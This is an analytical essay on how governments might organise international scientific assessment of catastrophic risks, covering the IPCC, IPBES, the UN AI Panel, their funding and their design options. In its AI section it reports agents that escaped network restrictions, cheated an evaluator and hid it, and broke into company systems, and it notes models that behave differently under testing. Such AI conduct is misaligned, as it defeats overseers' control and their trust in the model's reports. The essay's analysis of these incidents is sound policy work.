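Governments founded the chemicals panel only a month after adopting the Pandemic Agreement, so being tired of new panels does not fully explain why they left one out of the agreement. One difference is that the chemicals negotiators had been asked only for a panel, while the health negotiators had an entire treaty to finish and could give up a panel. WHO's many advisory groups may also have made a new one seem less necessary. Carlson and colleagues suspect that governments might be unwilling to create a scientific body that could challenge their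 decisions.

Another weakness of the proposal is that the panel could be slow to report. Carlson and colleagues admit that if it copied the IPCC's process, its first report might not appear until the late 2030s. They suggest publishing quicker reports early on and working with WHO groups that could keep reviews of new evidence up to date. Several of them have worked for the IPCC or IPBES, so they know these delays well but may also be inclined to favour the model.

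Governments could still create the panel through the General Assembly, the World Health Assembly or a separate agreement. Carlson and colleagues thought the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board could host the discussions, but the board is closing this year.

### What the record leaves out

| Panel | Early proposal | What governments decided | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPBES | 2005 | Agreed in 2010, founded in 2012 | Publishes assessments |
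| Chemicals, waste and pollution | UN resolution in 2022 | Founded in June 2025 | Has held its first plenary |
| Antimicrobial resistance | UN group's recommendation in 2019 | Requested in September 2024 | Not yet launched in November |
| Nuclear war | 2023 | Created in December 2024 | Report due in 2027 |
| Pandemics | 2020 | Left out of the 2025 treaty | No panel |

The rate of four approvals out of five probably overstates how often governments agree to a new panel, because most of these proposals already had a sponsor, such as France for biodiversity or Ireland and New Zealand for nuclear war. Proposals that no government takes up rarely leave a record of a vote. If there had been 20 such proposals, for example, governments would have approved four out of 25. The proposals without a government sponsor include the open letter's call for a UN Office on Strategic Threats and, for now, Bressler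 and Alstott's panel on global catastrophic risks.

The record also undercounts the times when governments strengthened an existing body, because doing so requires no founding conference and does not appear in a list of new institutions. For example, governments widened what existing bodies assess when the parties to the Montreal Protocol asked the ozone panels to examine aerosol injection, and when IPCC governments agreed to a chapter that covers tipping points.

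The panels in the table each cover a single subject, so they offer little evidence of whether governments would accept one that covers many. According to a memorandum submitting the Busan text to the UN General Assembly, biodiversity went beyond the mandate of any single UN body or treaty, so the Assembly was the right place to decide on IPBES. That argument applies even better to catastrophic risk. But environment ministries and the bodies overseeing several treaties wanted advice on biodiversity. A panel on eruptions, engineered pathogens and nuclear war would concern many ministries and might not be the main responsibility of any of them.

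## Where would an AI science panel sit?

Governments agreed in September 2024 to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel), which published its first report less than two years later. Any wider structure for catastrophic risk would have to fit around this panel or replace it. The panel works much faster than the IPCC, partly because it has no plenary, but its mandate excludes military uses of AI, including some of the most dangerous ones.

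### How the UN AI Panel works

The UN General Assembly set the panel's rules in a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends the members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members can share a nationality or an affiliation, UN staff cannot join, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest.

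The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote in August 2025, but the choice of members was more contentious. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, the Inquirer reported. The United States complained that the selection was not transparent, and it was one of only two countries to vote against the list in February 2026.

Governments have little control over what the panel writes once they have appointed its members. They can question its co-chairs up to twice a year, and they discuss its annual report at the yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN does not review or approve the findings, according to a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). In return, the panel has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe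 governments' options but should not tell them which to choose.

Governments can still close the panel. The General Assembly is due to review it in the session that starts in September 2027, well before the first members' terms end, and may decide then whether to continue it.

The panel's staff come from several parts of the UN. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to draw on the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which brings together UN organisations working on the subject. Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, explains that governments did not want to give the whole job to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says UN bodies compete for mandates and shrinking donor funds, sometimes by giving governments self-interested advice.

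The digital office coordinated the secretariat anyway. The credits of the panel's first report list nine people from that office, three editors from the United Nations University, and nine rapporteurs from five other parts of the UN, including its telecommunications agency and its human rights office. The agencies lent people within a few months, which is an encouraging precedent for a coordinating layer. But none of the rapporteurs came from WHO, whose help the panel would need for a report on AI and pandemics.

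### A report in three months

According to its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met in March 2026 and finished the report about three months later, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. It launched the report on 1 July, five days before governments gathered in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue.

The report covers seven areas, including health, jobs, security, human rights and child safety, and it discusses benefits as well as dangers. Its main conclusion is that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them. Officials who wait for clear evidence may therefore get it too late to act. The members also warn that the gap between capabilities and risk management could lead to catastrophe, but they do not estimate how likely this is.

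The panel worked so quickly that outsiders had little time to comment. It calls the report a foundation for wider consultation with external experts, whereas IPCC reports go through two rounds of review before publication. The panel's members affirm "broad" agreement with the findings but don't have to endorse every point.

The panel's second publication was about a single incident. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents (systems that can plan and act with little supervision) on cybersecurity tasks. Without a person directing the individual steps, the agents got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that should have stayed separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

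The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September, less than three months after the activity ended. The brief's web page lists its main sources as disclosures by the two companies, wider research, and an investigation by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. The panel concluded that stopping these agents does not show that people will be able to control more capable ones. It gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It reviewed methods from fields such as aviation and nuclear power but made no recommendations.

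A brief from an AI science panel would be hard to compare with an asteroid notice, which gives a percentage. The AI experts think nobody can yet calculate how likely an AI catastrophe is, so a coordinator would have to work with descriptions of what could go wrong.

The website of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists no other publications so far. The next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*. The panel's examples of possible subjects for future briefs include the environment, child safety and financial markets but not biological risk, although it can take up any pressing issue within its mandate.

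### Was it the agents or the company?

Critics think the panel pays too little attention to the people who build AI. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the preliminary report's definition of AI systems as machines that perceive, learn and act. The definition resembles earlier ones from the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but Salvaggio thinks the panel's changes make designers and developers even less visible. Salvaggio welcomes the report's statement that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm, but thinks the definition undermines it. Governments often copy UN definitions, so the wording could matter for years.

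In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make a similar complaint about the September brief. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces few rules. They wanted the panel to give more weight to legal liability, which would be a reason to act even for people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe. They also dislike passages that seem to attribute motives to the agents, such as a statement that agents "willingly" took a risk to benefit their group.

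The two sides are closer than this suggests. The panel's press release calls overlooked cybersecurity basics the immediate lesson of the incident, and the brief discusses liability, including difficulties in applying it to advanced AI. OpenAI could have both secured its systems badly and trained agents that look for ways around restrictions. A panel assessing such an incident needs security engineers and lawyers as well as people who study how training shapes an AI system's behaviour.

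### How much say should governments have?

The panel's independence was a compromise. According to Oweke, developing countries asked for a limited channel for governments to give the panel administrative guidance, and for a bigger role in nominating experts. Developed countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution, so the panel has to write its own rules of procedure. In the IPCC and IPBES, the plenary writes them.

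Almost everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. Oweke doubts that it can be, because four of its 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States.

While governments were still negotiating, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested a middle way in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. A committee of 15 to 20 experts, none with current ties to industry or government, would write the annual report with help from four working groups. A council of 40 member states would then approve it, by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus. A government that disagreed with a passage could add a footnote, but changing the text would require the support of two-thirds of the council.

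In a council of 40, two-thirds means 27 votes. Fourteen governments could block approval of the whole report, but they could not remove a sentence. Under Bressler and Alstott's 90% rule, 20 governments out of 193 could delete any line of a summary. The council's rule protects unwelcome findings much better, because the experts' text stands unless 27 governments vote to change it. The experts might still soften a passage if they expected that many governments to dislike it.

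Governments rejected this idea too and created a panel with neither a plenary nor a council. Oweke argues that isolating scientists completely from governments can make their findings irrelevant to policymakers. The review that starts in 2027 will be an early test of this, since governments will have to decide whether to keep a panel whose reports they did not help write.

### A separate report on AI safety

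The UN AI Panel is not the only international group that assesses AI. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government and its guests commissioned what is now the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, says in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that it took inspiration from the IPCC. The report has an advisory panel with representatives from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. Bengio also co-chairs the UN AI Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

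The latest edition came out in early 2026. At a February summit session on the report, Bengio singled out the rise of agents that can work for long periods and use the internet and people's login details, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). The incident at OpenAI began about three months later.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes how the safety report worked in its first year. The report covered only the risks of general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots. The chair had full editorial control. The writers used published sources and had no way to include companies' private data or classified information. Ireland's representative dissented from the interim version, calling its general tone "excessively negative".

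The 2026 safety report examines the technical risks in detail, while the UN AI Panel has a much wider remit and considers them alongside subjects such as jobs and languages. The panel's preliminary report cites the safety report for several central points, including the warning that safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. The two assessments share a leader and much of their evidence, so their agreement does not provide the independent confirmation that three orbit centres gave for asteroid 2024 YR4.

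Pouget and colleagues argue that the world needs more than one assessment because no single body can meet every demand. Including many governments makes a report more legitimate but slows it down. A broad report appeals to countries that care most about AI's benefits, but it can make the risks easy to overlook. If authors rely on peer-reviewed research, they miss the newest evidence, much of which companies keep private.

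Their solution was two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, with governments closely involved, as they are in the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a narrower one each year on the risks of advanced AI, perhaps hosted by the OECD, the International Science Council or the network of national AI safety institutes. The two groups could observe each other's meetings, hold joint events and share experts. But they should not become too closely tied, or the slower report would delay the faster one.

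Governments did almost the opposite of what this plan recommended for the UN. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led UN process might dilute the discussion of risk and still not win governments' support. There are now two expert-led reports and no report that governments approve. It is debatable whether the UN AI Panel has diluted the discussion of risk. Its first report covered seven areas, but its first brief was entirely about losing control of AI.

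### Why AI is awkward to assess

AI changes too quickly for the usual assessment cycle. The preliminary report cites a study finding that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would double ten times during a six-year IPCC cycle, a roughly thousandfold increase.

The second problem is that companies hold much of the evidence, and a faster cycle would not solve it. Any observatory with a good enough telescope can check an asteroid's path. But according to the preliminary report, government experts mainly see the test results that developers of the most advanced AI models choose to share, and the developers design most of the tests. Some models may also detect tests and behave differently during them.

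The General Assembly gave its panel no power to demand data. The September brief was possible because both companies published what they knew and METR could investigate. Hugging Face was also an outside victim with its own reasons to speak up. If agents misbehaved entirely within one company's systems, the panel might never hear about it.

AI also makes other hazards worse, which may explain why the experts whom Stauffer and colleagues surveyed found it missing from a standard list of 302 hazards. The effect is already visible in cybersecurity. The preliminary report describes how a model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The same ability can help defenders repair software or help attackers disrupt power or water supplies.

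The evidence on biology is less clear. The panel says studies show that AI is gradually lowering the expertise someone needs to develop and use a bioengineered agent. But it also says scientists cannot yet say with confidence how large this risk is, or under what conditions it could lead to a deliberate pandemic. Pandemic experts might underestimate the risk if they assumed that only a few trained specialists could make a dangerous pathogen. AI experts cannot correct that estimate without knowing which laboratory steps are hardest.

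### Who would assess an AI-assisted pandemic?

AI could fit into a wider structure in three obvious ways. The UN AI Panel could join a coordinated group of existing bodies. It could stay separate and supply findings to a new standalone panel on catastrophic risk. Or the new panel could have its own working group on AI, which would take over the subject.

The differences are easiest to see in a case that needs both AI experts and biologists. Suppose governments want to know whether a small group with little training could use AI to cause a pandemic. The table divides this into four questions and gives the most likely assessor for each.

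| Question | AI panel in a coordinated group | AI panel supplying a standalone panel | AI working group inside a standalone panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much can AI models help the group? | UN AI Panel | UN AI Panel | The AI working group |
| Which laboratory steps could still stop it? | No obvious body | Biologists on the standalone panel | Biologists on the same team |
| How far would the disease spread? | WHO's advisers | The standalone panel, using WHO's work | The standalone panel, using WHO's work |
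| What would happen to food, trade and public order? | Nobody, unless the coordinator commissions a study | The standalone panel | The standalone panel |

**A coordinated group** could start soonest. The UN AI Panel can choose the subject of a brief, set up a working group and consult outside experts without asking any other body, and the September brief suggests that it could answer the first question within a few months. The second question would be harder to assign, because the biological weapons treaty has had little capacity to review new science and the board that monitors pandemic preparedness is closing. A hybrid could fill this gap with two or three biosecurity experts of its own, who could work directly with the AI panel's members.

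But the AI panel covers malicious use of biology by private groups and excludes chemical and biological risks to the extent that they concern the military. It could therefore assess a terrorist group but not a government weapons programme, even if both used the same AI model for the same laboratory steps. The coordinator would have to ask someone else about the government programme, or publish an assessment that leaves out the actors with the most money and skill.

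**A standalone panel supplied by the UN AI Panel** would have one team responsible for the whole answer. Its main problem would be timing, because Bressler and Alstott expect their panel to spend 18 months to two years on a report. The length of task that AI can complete would grow roughly 6- to 23-fold in 18 months at the rates in the preliminary report, so a finding about AI in the first draft could be badly out of date by publication.

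The catastrophic risk panel could avoid this by making its conclusions conditional. For example, it could assess what would follow if AI let an untrained person complete a particular set of laboratory steps, and the UN AI Panel could report each year on how close the latest models were to doing so. The slower work on hospitals and food supplies would remain useful as AI capabilities changed. Both panels would have to agree on the threshold in advance and describe it without giving instructions to an attacker. The UN AI Panel would also have to agree to the extra work, since its mandate doesn't require it to provide assessments to another body.

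**A working group inside a standalone panel** would make cooperation between disciplines easiest, because biologists and AI researchers could write chapters together. It would also create a third international assessment of AI, unless governments closed the UN AI Panel. They could do this in the review that starts in 2027, but many would have good reason not to. A panel on catastrophes would not cover crop forecasts or AI tutors, which matter a great deal to countries that worry more about missing AI's benefits than about its dangers. If the UN AI Panel stayed open, the new working group would compete with it and with the safety report for the same experts and limited company data.

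Keeping the UN AI Panel separate seems better than absorbing it into a broader body, whether or not governments create a standalone panel on catastrophic risk. A separate AI panel can publish several times while the broader body drafts one report, and the broader body can concentrate on the consequences, which change more slowly.

None of these arrangements would by itself cover AI in nuclear weapons systems. If a nuclear-armed state used AI to detect incoming missiles, a false alarm could start a war, but the UN AI Panel is not allowed to study military uses. The UN's panel on nuclear war has a mandate to study the effects of such a war but not its causes. A standalone panel could take up the question only if its founders included military AI in its mandate, and in 2025 governments agreed without a vote to leave the subject out of the AI panel's mandate.

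## Who would pay, and would governments take part?

A coordinating layer or a new panel would need governments to contribute money and experts. The existing bodies were short of money in 2026, and the IPCC had no budget for the new year until four weeks before it began.

### What the existing bodies have to spend

The IPCC depends on voluntary contributions. In 2025 it received 3.8 million Swiss francs (about $4.4 million) and spent 6.9 million ($8.1 million), according to the IPCC paper on fundraising. It covered the difference from its savings, which fell from 17.8 million francs to 14.7 million during the year. The secretariat has left a post vacant and reduced staff travel.

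The paper also projects the IPCC's finances up to 2029. To carry on as planned without using its savings, the IPCC would need an average of 8.2 million francs a year, more than twice what it received in 2025. If contributions stayed at the 2025 level, the money would run out by the end of 2028, possibly before the last of the three main volumes. On that income, the IPCC could stay solvent in the long term only with severe cuts. It would hold every meeting online from 2027 and would not edit, translate or print any of the new reports.

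Such cuts would be hardest on countries with few specialists, whose delegates already struggle to keep up. A delegate who joins a line-by-line negotiation online, without a translated draft, will probably have less influence than one in the room. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Niger already complained at the February 2026 IPBES plenary that the full summary was not available in every UN language, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

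A panel can approve a budget without receiving the money to cover it. By June 2026 the IPCC had received only 19% of its budget for the year, one of its officials told delegates at climate talks in Bonn, according to PINA. In March, IPCC Chair Jim Skea had told Inside Climate News that the panel should have enough money to finish its current reports, although he saw risks in the worst-case scenarios.

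IPBES works on a similar scale. Its plenary adopted a budget of $10.3 million for 2023 and a provisional $10.1 million for 2024, according to IPBES's *Financial and budgetary arrangements for the Platform* (2023). The UN AI Panel relies heavily on staff borrowed from other organisations, whose budgets presumably cover much of its cost.

None of these figures includes the authors' time. The IPCC chose 664 experts for its three main volumes in August 2025. If each gives 300 hours, valued at $100 an hour, their work is worth about $20 million, or $5 million a year over four years. That is more than all governments paid into the trust fund in 2025. The estimate of 300 hours may be too low.

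### What the United States has left

On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including 31 UN entities, and to stop funding them, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). IISD's *US Withdraws from 65 International Organizations, UN Agencies*, which counts 65, names the IPCC and IPBES as the two science-policy bodies on the list.

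The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), also covers several bodies that coordinate others, including the UN's Chief Executives Board, UN-Oceans, UN-Water and UN-Energy. The Board's members are agency heads, not governments, so the United States cannot leave it as it would leave a treaty. For UN entities, withdrawal under the order means ending participation and funding as far as the law allows. The United States now opposes the Board, which is a possible home for a coordinating layer.

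UNSCEAR, the ozone panels and the asteroid network are not on the list. A coordinator that linked all the existing bodies would therefore connect some that the United States still supports with others it has abandoned. NASA, which chairs the asteroid network, might be able to send staff to a forum hosted by WMO but not to one run by the Board.

The IPCC has lost US funding but still draws on American experts. Its trust fund has shrunk by roughly 30% in recent years, which Inside Climate News attributes to the loss of US funding and uneven support from other countries. About 50 US authors and reviewers were still working on the reports in spring 2026, partly because observer organisations as well as governments can nominate authors. Bloomberg Government's *Major United Nations Report Faces Budget Woes Amid US Pull Back* (2026) reported that the US absence from the IPCC's March meeting showed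 where European countries and China could play a bigger part.

IPBES Chair David Obura asked members for pledges to fill the gap left by the United States, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Six countries joined around the time of the February plenary, and two of them, Malta and Cyprus, soon committed money. The new members are unlikely to replace the United States, a founding member. IPBES described US scientists and officials as among its most engaged contributors, in a statement republished in Maine Environmental News' *United States’ Announced Intention to Withdraw from Participation in IPBES* (2026).

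The United States was already putting pressure on the IPBES budget in 2017. IDDRI, a French research institute, reported that the US delegation at that year's session made proposals that could have paralysed the platform the following year. Donor countries said they could not pay more because of austerity at home, while some countries that gave nothing argued that only developed countries should contribute. The plenary settled on what IDDRI called a "survival" budget.

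### A timetable dispute that reached the budget

The IPCC's governments had to decide on the budget and the publication dates of the three main volumes at their October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa. They decided on neither, and Skea suspended the meeting. The delegates did reduce seven possible timetables to four, which Bomzan lists.

| Timetable | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Emissions cuts |
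|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Under all four timetables, only the physical science volume would be ready for the technical phase of the Paris Agreement's global stocktake, which ends in June 2028. Antigua and Barbuda proposed finishing all three volumes by April 2028, but this did not reach the final list. Governments are now arguing mainly about whether the other two volumes should appear before the stocktake concludes at the climate summit in late 2028.

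Many developed countries want all three volumes in 2028, and so do the small island states and the least developed countries, according to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026). The dispute is therefore not simply between rich and poor countries. India says a compressed schedule would prevent developing countries' scientists from taking part properly. Saudi Arabia makes a similar argument about governments with limited capacity, and prefers the third timetable. Russia also prefers it, and thinks there is little risk that a longer schedule would drive authors away or leave the literature out of date.

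Governments have had this problem for almost a decade. In 2017 they considered cutting the IPCC's cycle to five years to match the stocktake, extending it to ten years with updates halfway, or keeping it at seven years and adding special reports. The group that studied these options could not agree on one either.

The resumed session, held online in early December, approved a budget of about 10 million francs ($11.7 million) for 2027. A French diplomatic source told AFP that countries opposed to publication in 2028 had first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the IPCC's work, but gave way when a coalition from five continents resisted and China changed its position (*ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos*, La Nación). France is on the other side of the timetable dispute, so India or Saudi Arabia might describe the talks differently.

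The agreement may also be weaker than it looks. According to Carbon Brief, Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, called the IPCC's announcement "optimistic", even "misleading", because work would continue "under very difficult conditions". Carbon Brief also reported that Skea said in April that the IPCC could publish everything by the end of 2028 only if governments chose a timetable before the end of 2026. They have now put off the choice until March 2027. Unless Skea's deadline was less strict than it sounded, the first and fourth timetables are no longer possible.

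A coordinator that wanted to use the IPCC's volume on impacts would have to plan around an uncertain publication date. It would also have to allow for another budget dispute, because a government that cannot get the schedule it wants can still block consensus on the budget.

### UN80 and shared secretariats

The UN is also short of money. Its regular budget comes from compulsory dues, but many governments pay late and some do not pay in full. In January 2026 Guterres warned member states that the UN could run out of cash by July. The General Assembly had already approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for the year, about 7% less than in 2025.

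Guterres launched the UN80 reforms in March 2025. They cover administrative savings, a review of the thousands of tasks that governments have given the UN, and possible structural changes such as mergers. The proposal closest to a shared science secretariat is the review of who should host UNSCEAR's secretariat. A new host might fill UNSCEAR's vacant posts sooner, but the review concerns only that committee's staff and would not merge its work with another panel's.

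Sharing offices would probably save little. The IPCC pays WMO 300,000 francs a year for administrative services, about 4% of what the IPCC spent in 2025. Even if another body did this work for free, the saving would cover less than a tenth of the IPCC's 2025 deficit. Meetings, travel and translation cost far more. The IPCC projects that severe cuts to these and other activities would reduce its 2027 spending from 9.8 million francs to 3.1 million.

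UN80 could still help a coordinating layer by making agencies more willing to share work they can no longer afford alone. But agencies that are losing posts might refuse to lend it staff.

### What each option might cost

For a rough comparison, suppose each staff member costs $200,000 a year, including benefits and office space, and each trip to a meeting costs $4,000. Other costs include outside review, translation, publishing and the host's fee.

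| Option | Paid staff | Trips a year | Other costs | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum of chairs | 1–2 | 10–40 | $30,000–100,000 | $0.3–0.7 million |
| Hybrid | 5–10 | 60–140 | $150,000–400,000 | $1.4–3 million |
| Standalone panel of independent experts | 12 | 200 | $800,000 | $4 million |
| Standalone panel with a plenary | Based on IPBES and IPCC budgets | – | – | $10–12 million |

The forum could range from ten chairs meeting once a year to 20 people meeting twice a year. The hybrid would add 25 to 50 authors, who would meet twice a year to write one report. The independent panel would have 25 members and 75 authors working on several reports, and all of them would meet twice a year. These sizes are guesses. If a hybrid needed 20 staff, for example, its upper cost figure would rise by $2 million.

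The estimate for the independent panel may be low. In 2009 the planners of the UN's ocean assessment expected to spend $4 million to $5.6 million a year, and prices have risen considerably since. Bressler and Alstott's comparison figure for the IPGCR, about $4.5 million a year, also looks too low for a panel whose delegates vote on every line.

Unpaid work would add to each total. If each author gave 300 hours over two years, and that time were valued at $100 an hour, it would be worth about $0.4 million to $0.75 million a year in the hybrid and $1.1 million in the independent panel. A panel as large as the IPCC would use unpaid work worth about $5 million a year.

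Any of these options would cost each government little if all of them contributed. But the IPCC's deficit in 2025 was only 3.1 million Swiss francs ($3.6 million), and its member governments did not cover it. The money for a new body might well come from the same environment and science ministries that fund the IPCC, and the independent panel would need almost as much as the IPCC received from all its contributors in 2025.

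### Share the shortage or find new funders?

Scarce funding is a good argument for a forum of chairs, which could run for a year on less than a tenth of what the IPCC spent in 2025 and would avoid paying for a second set of climate or radiation experts. But a forum has little to coordinate if its members lack the money to finish their own reports, and one unfunded body could delay a joint project that the others are ready to start.

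A hybrid would be less exposed to governments withdrawing if it recruited scientists as individuals. Some American scientists still work as IPCC authors even though their government has left. A hybrid studying the loss of sunlight could hire a climate modeller for two years without waiting for the IPCC's plenary. It would still depend on published climate research, which governments also fund.

A new panel could go further and have its own members and funders. Ten governments could fund the independent version by contributing $400,000 each. If one left, the other nine would each have to add about $44,000, and no government outside the group could block the budget. The UN AI Panel won 117 votes despite American opposition, so other governments might join a new panel without the United States, though voting for a panel is a much smaller commitment than paying for one.

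A panel with separate status could still lose funding if a major contributor withdrew. IPBES is outside the UN and has its own members and trust fund, but the American withdrawal still left a funding gap. A new panel would be safer if no single contributor paid a large share of its budget. It would also be safer if funders did not move money to it from the IPCC or IPBES, because that would weaken the bodies whose findings it needed.

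A club of ten would also struggle to persuade other countries that it was fair. If its members were mostly rich countries, India's complaint about participation would apply more strongly to it than to the IPCC, where every government has a seat. The founders could appoint experts from non-contributing countries and pay for their travel. On the assumptions in the table, covering half of the independent panel's trips would cost $400,000 a year, a tenth of its budget. This would make the authors more representative, but the ten funders would still control the money.

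Whichever option governments choose, the founders could ask for several years of funding before hiring anyone. The IPCC is already asking its members for multi-year pledges. Three years of the larger hybrid would cost about $9 million, less than the IPCC's approved budget for 2027 alone.

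## How do the options compare on hard cases?

The cheapest option would be poor value if it missed the disasters that matter most. Political scientists have debated for decades whether one central institution or several loosely linked ones handle a global problem better. Most of their evidence comes from institutions that make rules, so only some of their arguments apply to bodies that assess research.

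### One institution or many?

Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, defend what they call a regime complex, a set of loosely linked institutions that deal with the same issue and have no overall hierarchy. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Climate change is many separate problems, such as limiting emissions, paying for adaptation and stopping one country from cooling the planet on its own.
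2. Governments have such different interests and beliefs that any single set of rules they all accepted would have little effect.
3. Once a single institution exists, it is hard to create a rival, even one that would work better.
4. Nobody knows which measures will work, so it helps to try several.
5. Therefore, loosely linked institutions can do better than any comprehensive regime that governments would realistically accept.

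Keohane and Victor's example of the third premise is the Kyoto Protocol's scheme for carbon credits from developing countries. Studies suggested that perhaps two-thirds of the credits did not represent real cuts in emissions, but negotiators found the scheme very hard to reform. Keohane and Victor accept that an effective and adaptable single regime would probably be better still, if governments could agree on one. They also warn that loosely linked institutions can obstruct each other.

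They treat the IPCC's assessments as quite distinct from efforts to regulate emissions, and their premises apply to assessment unevenly. The fourth applies fully, because experts are still working out how to estimate unprecedented disasters. The second applies less strongly, because a report does not oblige anyone to cut emissions and governments have less reason to weaken it, although some still try. The third hardly applies, since anyone can publish a rival assessment. The British government did so in 2006 with the Stern Review on the economics of climate change. Pouget and colleagues point out that the review influenced the UN's work without any formal link to it. The first premise supports both sides, because hazards differ enough to need separate experts, but assessing a famine after an eruption takes several kinds of expert at once.

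Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues (2009), in *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures*, agree that some fragmentation is unavoidable but think its effects depend on its degree:

1. A small group of like-minded governments can often reach agreement faster than the whole world can.
2. The countries left out may refuse to join later, and powerful countries gain leverage when weaker ones cannot negotiate as a bloc.
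3. Institutions do the most harm when their basic rules conflict and major countries support different ones.
4. Therefore, closely integrated institutions are often a realistic second best to a universal one, but conflicting institutions generally make matters worse.

Industrialised countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol fairly quickly, but two years later only 10 developing countries had ratified it, and China and India joined only after substantial changes. A science panel that ten rich governments founded by themselves could also have difficulty getting developing countries to join.

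The third premise needs adjusting for assessment, because a government can learn from two contradictory estimates if the experts explain why they differ, whereas a company cannot obey two contradictory rules. Contradictory reports do more harm when each major power promotes the one it prefers. That could easily happen with catastrophic risk, since the United States has withdrawn from the IPCC and voted against the UN AI Panel.

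For AI governance, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, reach a conditional conclusion:

1. A central institution concentrates political power, avoids duplicated work and makes it cheaper for small countries to take part.
2. It also takes a long time to create, can be slow to adapt, and gives lobbyists a single target.
3. If it demands strict commitments, fewer countries will join.
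4. The size of these effects depends on how governments design it.
5. Therefore, a well-designed central body with a coherent set of issues could be an improvement, but a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. Governments should first monitor whether existing institutions are filling the gaps.

Trade talks show how much slower large negotiations can be. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38%.

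The points about cost and delay apply directly to assessment, because a government with few specialists cannot follow eight separate bodies, and the chemicals panel took more than three years to set up. The point about political power is mostly irrelevant to assessment. Cihon and colleagues use the World Trade Organization as their example of a powerful central body, but its power comes from rules that its members value, which no science panel could offer. The trade-off between strict commitments and wide membership is also milder for a panel, since joining one commits a government to very little. But if every member has to approve the text, a larger membership may produce a more cautious report.

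These arguments support dispersed institutions more strongly in assessment than in rule-making, because two reports on the same subject do less damage than two sets of rules. The case for a central body has to rest on cost, easier participation and catching interactions that separate bodies miss.

### A large eruption and a failed harvest

Three invented cases show how the options might work. In each, the coordinating layer can arrange joint reports but has no experts of its own. The hybrid has a few experts and some money. The standalone panel follows Bressler and Alstott's rules, including the 90% vote. The timings are rough estimates based on how long existing bodies take.

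Suppose a magnitude 7 eruption in April cools the main farming regions for several years. Volcano observatories and weather agencies would detect the eruption within hours and could warn governments without a new body's help. Governments would then need to know, before the next planting season, how much food the world could grow and which countries would run short.

| Question | Coordinating layer | Hybrid | Standalone panel |
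|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the mandate? | FAO and WMO for parts of it | The hybrid, for the link between cooling and food | The panel, if the eruption could cause a global collapse |
| Who writes? | A working group that FAO and WMO recruit | Its own experts, with outside crop and climate scientists | Volunteers, led by a natural scientist and a social scientist |
| How long does it take? | 6 to 12 months | 1 to 3 months with a food model ready, or about a year without one | 18 months to two years |
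| Who can block it? | Either agency, by refusing to sponsor it | The hybrid's steering committee | Just over 10% of the governments voting |
| Who must respond? | Nobody, except on ozone | Nobody, except on ozone | Nobody |

The exception is that the parties to the Montreal Protocol would have to consider any damage the ozone panels reported, while no equivalent body would have to consider the grain shortage.

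The speed of an assessment would depend more on preparation than on the choice of institution. A team that had already modelled several sizes of eruption could measure the gas from the real one, choose the closest scenario and publish within weeks. The standalone panel might prepare best, because it could give a full team two years for the work. But its rules would be far too slow after the eruption, and two harvests might fail before delegates had voted on the summary. To avoid this delay, its founders could let the working group's board issue short updates without a vote.

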